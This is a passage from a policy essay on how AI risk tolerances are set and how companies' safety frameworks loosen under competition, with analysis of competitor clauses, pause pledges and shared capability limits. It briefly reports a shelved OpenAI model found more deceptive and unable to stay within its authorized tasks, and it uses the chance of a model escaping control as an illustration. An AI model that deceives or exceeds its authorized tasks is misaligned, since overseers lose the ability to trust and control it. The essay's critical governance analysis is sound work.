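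Deciding who belongs on the panel is harder. Dangerous models can harm people in every country, but the companies that build the most capable ones are mostly in the United States and China. An American panel would leave out most of the people at risk. A global panel would represent them better, but no existing body could make a developer follow its decision.

### The case for a regulator

Regulators already set tolerances in nuclear power and aviation. A regulator can apply the same limit to every company and obtain secret information about attackers that a citizens' panel couldn't see. It also gains nothing from a model's release. With the veto that Koessler and colleagues suggested, it could stop a model that exceeds the limit.

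A regulator that sets the number can also give the public a say. Frank Layfield, who led the long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, recommended that Britain's HSE write down the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that others could debate them. HSE published its guidance on tolerable nuclear risk after the inquiry. In the ONR consultation that opened in July 2026, officials likewise propose the numbers, and anyone can object before they take effect.

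Nuclear regulators could study the operating records of plants that changed slowly, but an AI regulator would have to judge models that may be out of date within months, using tests that mostly come from the developers. If it set a number too early, it might ban a useful model or approve a dangerous one. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing a range and revising it on a fixed schedule. It would also need to hire people who understand the models, but AI companies can usually pay them more.

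### The case for company discretion

Developers know their models best and can act before a regulator has finished gathering evidence. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra more than three weeks before confirming that the model met the Critical threshold. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic made clear that it may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. A rigid rule that treated anything below the threshold as safe might have discouraged both companies from acting early.

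Discretion also lets a company go further than the law requires. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company might publish fewer voluntary commitments if breaking one could bring a penalty.

These are good reasons to let developers set stricter limits than an outside body does, but not looser ones. A company that releases a model gets the revenue, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so its executives may be too willing to accept the risk even if they care a great deal about safety. An outside tolerance could act as a maximum, leaving the company free to pause early, add safeguards or choose a lower number.

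### When large developers help write the rules

Outside control risks what economists call regulatory capture, in which the companies a rule is meant to restrain shape it to suit themselves. Large developers could argue for limits so loose that they change nothing, or for expensive procedures that smaller rivals can't afford.

Large AI developers can influence the standards they are held to in several ways. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it takes account of industry-consensus best practices, which the largest developers help to create. OpenAI consults the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with other large developers, when it assesses risks. It has also proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build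 more capable AI* (2026), the company left the exact threshold open but suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A company that helps choose the measure can favor one on which it expects to do well.

OpenAI replies that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, so each needs to know that the others face the same rules. Developers can add that regulators without their technical knowledge might write rules that are impossible to follow. They can also point out that the heaviest duties fall on them. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of its requirements, so the law is a poor way to keep newcomers out.

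Exempting small companies is a fair answer to the worry about smaller rivals. It does less to answer the worry about loose limits, because it doesn't make the rules stricter for large companies. SB 53 and the EU code set no maximum probability, which suits large developers, but this doesn't prove regulatory capture, since lawmakers may have agreed that the science was too immature.

A more direct test is whether a rule makes the companies that helped write it do anything new. The December commitments add little to OpenAI's oversight because it already had a board safety committee and had brought in four outside assessors the month before. The minimum internal standards due in January could require more, but OpenAI will write those itself.

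## Whether budgets loosen under competition

A company that sets its own limit can loosen it when a rival pulls ahead. Whether companies do this depends partly on how loosening is defined, because a single revision can loosen some rules while tightening others.

Drift is a change that permits more risk without new evidence that the old limit was too strict. Suppose a developer finds that its filter misses 0.5% of harmful answers, when it had assumed 1%. It could let the model comply with twice as many dangerous requests and the total risk would stay where it was. That isn't drift, because the old training limit was stricter than the tolerance required. But finding that a limit is expensive, hard to meet or ignored by a rival is not evidence that it was too strict. A company that loosens a limit in such a case is accepting more risk, though it may have good reasons to do so.

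Drift can take four forms. Take a company that will not release a model if more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests get through:

| What changes | A looser version of the rule |
|---|---|
| The number | The limit becomes 1 in 1,000 |
| The definition or test | The limit stays at 1 in 10,000, but requests disguised as coursework no longer count as dangerous |
| The consequence | If the model exceeds the limit, the company will only consider holding it back |
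| The baseline | The model may let through up to 10% more than the riskiest rival's model |

Only the first kind of change is easy to spot from outside. In its June 2026 framework, xAI made a change of the first kind by dropping both published rates, and perhaps one of the second kind by tying its strongest weapons safeguards to requests that show intent. xAI hasn't published the criteria that replaced the rates, so outsiders can't tell whether they are looser.

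### How a comparison with rivals can ratchet upward

A changed baseline is the form of loosening most closely tied to competition. Companies often assess only a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, because this is easier to measure than total risk. The baseline might be a human expert, the models available in a particular year or the company's own previous model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this approach generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, but they are concerned about companies that use a competitor's model as the baseline.

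Suppose two companies follow the rule that each release may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest rival's model. The first company's model carries a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 10,000. The second may then release a model at 1.1 in 10,000, the first may answer with one at 1.21, and so on. After n releases, the permitted risk is the starting risk × 1.1ⁿ:

| Releases | Permitted yearly chance of disaster | Multiple of the start |
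|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.46 in 10,000 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 2.14 in 10,000 | 2.14 |
| 25 | 10.8 in 10,000 | 10.8 |

The permitted risk more than doubles in eight rounds, although both companies follow the rule and neither learns anything new about the danger. If they compared every release with the original model instead, the limit would stay at 1.1 in 10,000.

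Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, a race to the bottom, in which one careless company releases a dangerous model and the others lower their safeguards to match. In both cases, companies end up following the standard of the least responsible one.

Whether competition loosens a budget depends on which rival a company has to match. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If the state of the art means the safest system already running, permitted risk can only stay the same or fall.

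### Competitor clauses

By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Most of these provisions were recent. OpenAI's 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had none, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft and Amazon say only that they consider what a model adds to tools already available, which might include other companies' models.

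A clause OpenAI introduced in April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework itself adds that OpenAI will share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

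The last condition prevents the ratchet in the table, since OpenAI could never take more risk than its riskiest rival, but it still allows a single large jump. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards hold the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, and a rival releases a model with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until its own model was just under 1 in 1,000, almost ten times the earlier level, and its model would still be less risky than the rival's.

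The condition on overall risk would have to stop that jump. If the two models' risks add up, the total goes from 11 in 10,000 to nearly 20 in 10,000, which is surely a meaningful increase. But if every attacker would have used the rival's model anyway, the total hardly changes. OpenAI justifies the clause with something like the second case, arguing that a rival's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. This is fair, because time and money spent on a safeguard that attackers can easily bypass might do more good elsewhere.

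Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish which case it is in. It would first have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, and capability can be hard to judge even in a company's own model. When Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company would also have to show that its rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard because rivals keep some safeguards secret and others can't be seen in a model's answers. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

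Even with perfect information, total misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. Some harms don't depend on attackers. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice does more damage the more people use it, whatever its competitors do. Loss of control is another example. If one model has a 1% chance of escape, adding a second with the same chance raises the chance of at least one escape to about 2%, and the two models might also make each other more dangerous.

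Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. The brief's comparison is to an aviation company asking a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

The clause in OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company lower its safeguards, but adopting it did not by itself lower any. OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when that happens.

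### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions, which makes it the easiest company to criticize. A company that never explained its changes would look better in a list like this one:

| Date | Change | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three | Test |
| October 2024 | Broader competitor clause | Baseline |
| May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Definition |
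| February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Consequence |
| May 2026 | New wording for the chemical and biological threshold | Definition |

None of these changed a numeric risk tolerance, because Anthropic had not published one.

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, but a model can change a lot in six months. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, for example, it would grow 1.7-fold between tests three months apart and 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. Better tests could make up for the longer interval, so it isn't clear that this change increased the risk.

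Another 2024 change fits the definition of drift more closely. The first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, even if developers scaled it up sixfold. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and said that current techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It updated the policy to note the problem, arguing that the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. Anthropic had learned that the requirement was hard to meet, but not that it was too strict.

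The competitor clause changed more in substance. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic no longer had to consult the government first, but it promised that if it loosened its restrictions, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. It reasoned that, with a competitor already posing such a risk, the extra risk from its own models would be small. According to Williams and colleagues, small increases of this sort can accumulate unnoticed across an industry.

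In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that protects its more dangerous models from theft. Among the attackers the standard had to cover, the old text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. It took effect eight days before the company announced that it was first applying the standard, to Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it could achieve.

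The most consequential revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. What Anthropic does when it reaches a danger level therefore depends on what its rivals are doing, so the revision also changes the baseline.

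The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund billion-dollar training runs for a company whose safety commitments reduced returns.

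Kaplan could be right that the world would be less safe if Anthropic stopped and a more careless company took the lead. But this argument is about rivals and is not evidence that the old trigger for a pause was too cautious, so the change counts as drift by the definition above. The same rewrite that reduced Anthropic's commitments also introduced its risk reports, so the company now discloses more.

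The May 2026 revision is harder to classify as looser or stricter. Anthropic said it changed the threshold to better match the threat, which could mean either. The direction would be obvious if the threshold included a number.

### The 2026 review of weakened commitments

In July 2026, an Illinois NPR station's website carried a short WBUR item, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). It was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the third-party review whose overall grades were discussed earlier.

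The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mainly on public documents and also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas the experts knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger levels. Some made their new positions depend on what competitors do. In OpenAI's case, a reviewer pointed to the competitor clause described above. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They also thought that the companies' shared condition, that a company need not apply its rules strictly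 when rivals don't apply similar ones, encourages a race to the bottom.

This is good evidence that the texts changed in the same direction at four competing companies. It is weaker evidence of how much more risk the companies now accept, because the reviewers graded policies and could not measure that. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but in the institute's detailed findings that judgment comes from one reviewer and concerns Anthropic. The institute also advocates in this debate. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said on releasing the index that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

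Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its safety framework still earned the highest mark of the nine, a B−, so the grades don't show a collapse. A company can weaken a detailed policy and still be ahead of a rival that never wrote one.

### Pauses, a shelved release and a delay

When the institute wrote its report, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But their support depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first. Within five months, two of the companies had slowed down without any such agreement.

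OpenAI was the first to slow down, announcing on August 18, 2026, that it was slowing its training after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed training and testing its most capable models on October 1. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

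Both pauses followed a failure. They show that OpenAI will accept some delay after something has visibly gone wrong, but they don't amount to a promise to stop beforehand.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is more relevant to a violation budget. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In the language of constrained training, the standard was binding because it changed what OpenAI released. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but the standard is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had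 failed.

Anthropic's delay was the only one of these decisions that, by the company's account, did not follow an incident or a bad test result. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is the opposite of drift, since the company tightened a requirement and delayed its own model to meet it. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers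 from capabilities to safety work.

The delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

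However, the estimate measures the timing of capabilities, and Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the model from theft and align it better. Six weeks of security work could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Nobody has published an estimate of that reduction, so the figure of two to three days isn't enough to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

Amodei sees such decisions as part of a "Race to the Top". He writes that when job candidates tell a company they turned it down because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, the company soon becomes more interested in that practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence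 while its own best practices remain inadequate.

The upward pull of competition does not appear strong, because companies had yet to copy many of one another's best practices when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored their policies. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would have scored 51%, almost three times the median. So competition had spread the idea of a safety framework much further than the strongest practices.

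### Making loosening visible and harder

The simplest remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy like those Anthropic publishes with many of its revisions. Anthropic's public list has no redline for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which broadened the competitor clause and removed the commitment to pause. Readers most need another kind of record for these two versions, because a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable.

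A better record would mark each commitment in the old policy as kept, tightened, loosened or dropped in the new one. For anything looser, the company would give its evidence that the old limit was too strict, or admit that it has none and is accepting more risk for another reason. Anthropic would then have had to say in its notice of the May 2026 threshold whether the change tightened or loosened it.

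Disclosure doesn't stop a company from loosening a limit, so loosening one could also require outside approval. Anthropic's 2023 clause included a mild version of this requirement, a duty to consult governments first. A company should still be free to tighten its limits at once, without approval. An approver would need to compare each proposal with the limit in force on a fixed date, since someone who looked at the eight 10% steps one at a time might reasonably approve them all. The main drawback is that companies may set loose limits from the start if they know they will need permission to relax strict ones.

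Courts could also discourage loosening. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognizes a risk, guards against it and then weakens its safeguards to match a rival can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The company may not escape liability by arguing that the rival's model would have caused the harm anyway. In some jurisdictions, a worker who developed cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines can hold each mine's owner liable, even though no single owner's precautions would have prevented the illness. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave this kind of liability in place. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own.

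### Shared limits

A limit that binds every company would deal with competition more directly, because no rival could gain by ignoring it. OpenAI and Amodei each proposed something of this kind on November 30, 2026.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin describes the plan, its first capability threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

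Loosening a limit because safety methods have improved is not drift if someone checks the improvement. Human ability is a riskier baseline. If it includes what people can do with AI, each better model raises the baseline against which companies judge the next, much as each release did in the 10% example.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which its leaders call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A model assigns a probability p to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next in a text. Its perplexity is

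e^(average of −ln p).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, and OpenAI has published its own scores. But scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. A later switch to harder text would raise scores, which would loosen the limit even if the minimum stayed the same. Further training or better tools can also make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity.

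The proposal outlines a shared budget, but it does not yet give a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking it.

Amodei proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and an agency could extend that period. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so states could be stricter.

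A waiting period is easier to check than a probability, and it doesn't get shorter when a rival behaves badly. But it isn't a risk tolerance, because a dangerous model may be no safer when the wait ends. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout.

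Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. As long as some capable developers stay outside a shared limit, the companies inside it can still make the argument Anthropic made in February, citing foreign rivals instead of domestic ones.

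### Cost limits in training

There is no public evidence that competition has loosened the cost limits companies use in training, but there is no good evidence against it either, because companies rarely publish these limits and outsiders can't compare them over time. Academic research doesn't settle the question. Robotics researchers have used a limit of 25 since 2019, and Safe RLHF tightened its limit from 0 to −3 between rounds, but the researchers in both cases had no product to sell.

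Cost limits could drift in the same four ways. An engineer could raise the limit b, relabel borderline answers as harmless, cap the weight λ so that training tolerates a violation, or define the limit as a share of an unconstrained model's violations. Relaxing the limit during training by a fixed rule is not drift, but it may become drift if the developer lowers the penalty for relaxing it when training the next model.

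Relabeling would be especially hard to notice. Suppose a developer trains two successive models under a limit of 5% harmful answers and rewrites its annotation guidelines in between. The second model meets the limit, but 8% of its answers would have counted as harmful under the old guidelines. By that standard, the permitted harm has risen by 60%, although the limit b hasn't changed. The developer could catch this by scoring every new model with both the previous and the new cost models and prompts, and could publish both rates without revealing the prompts.
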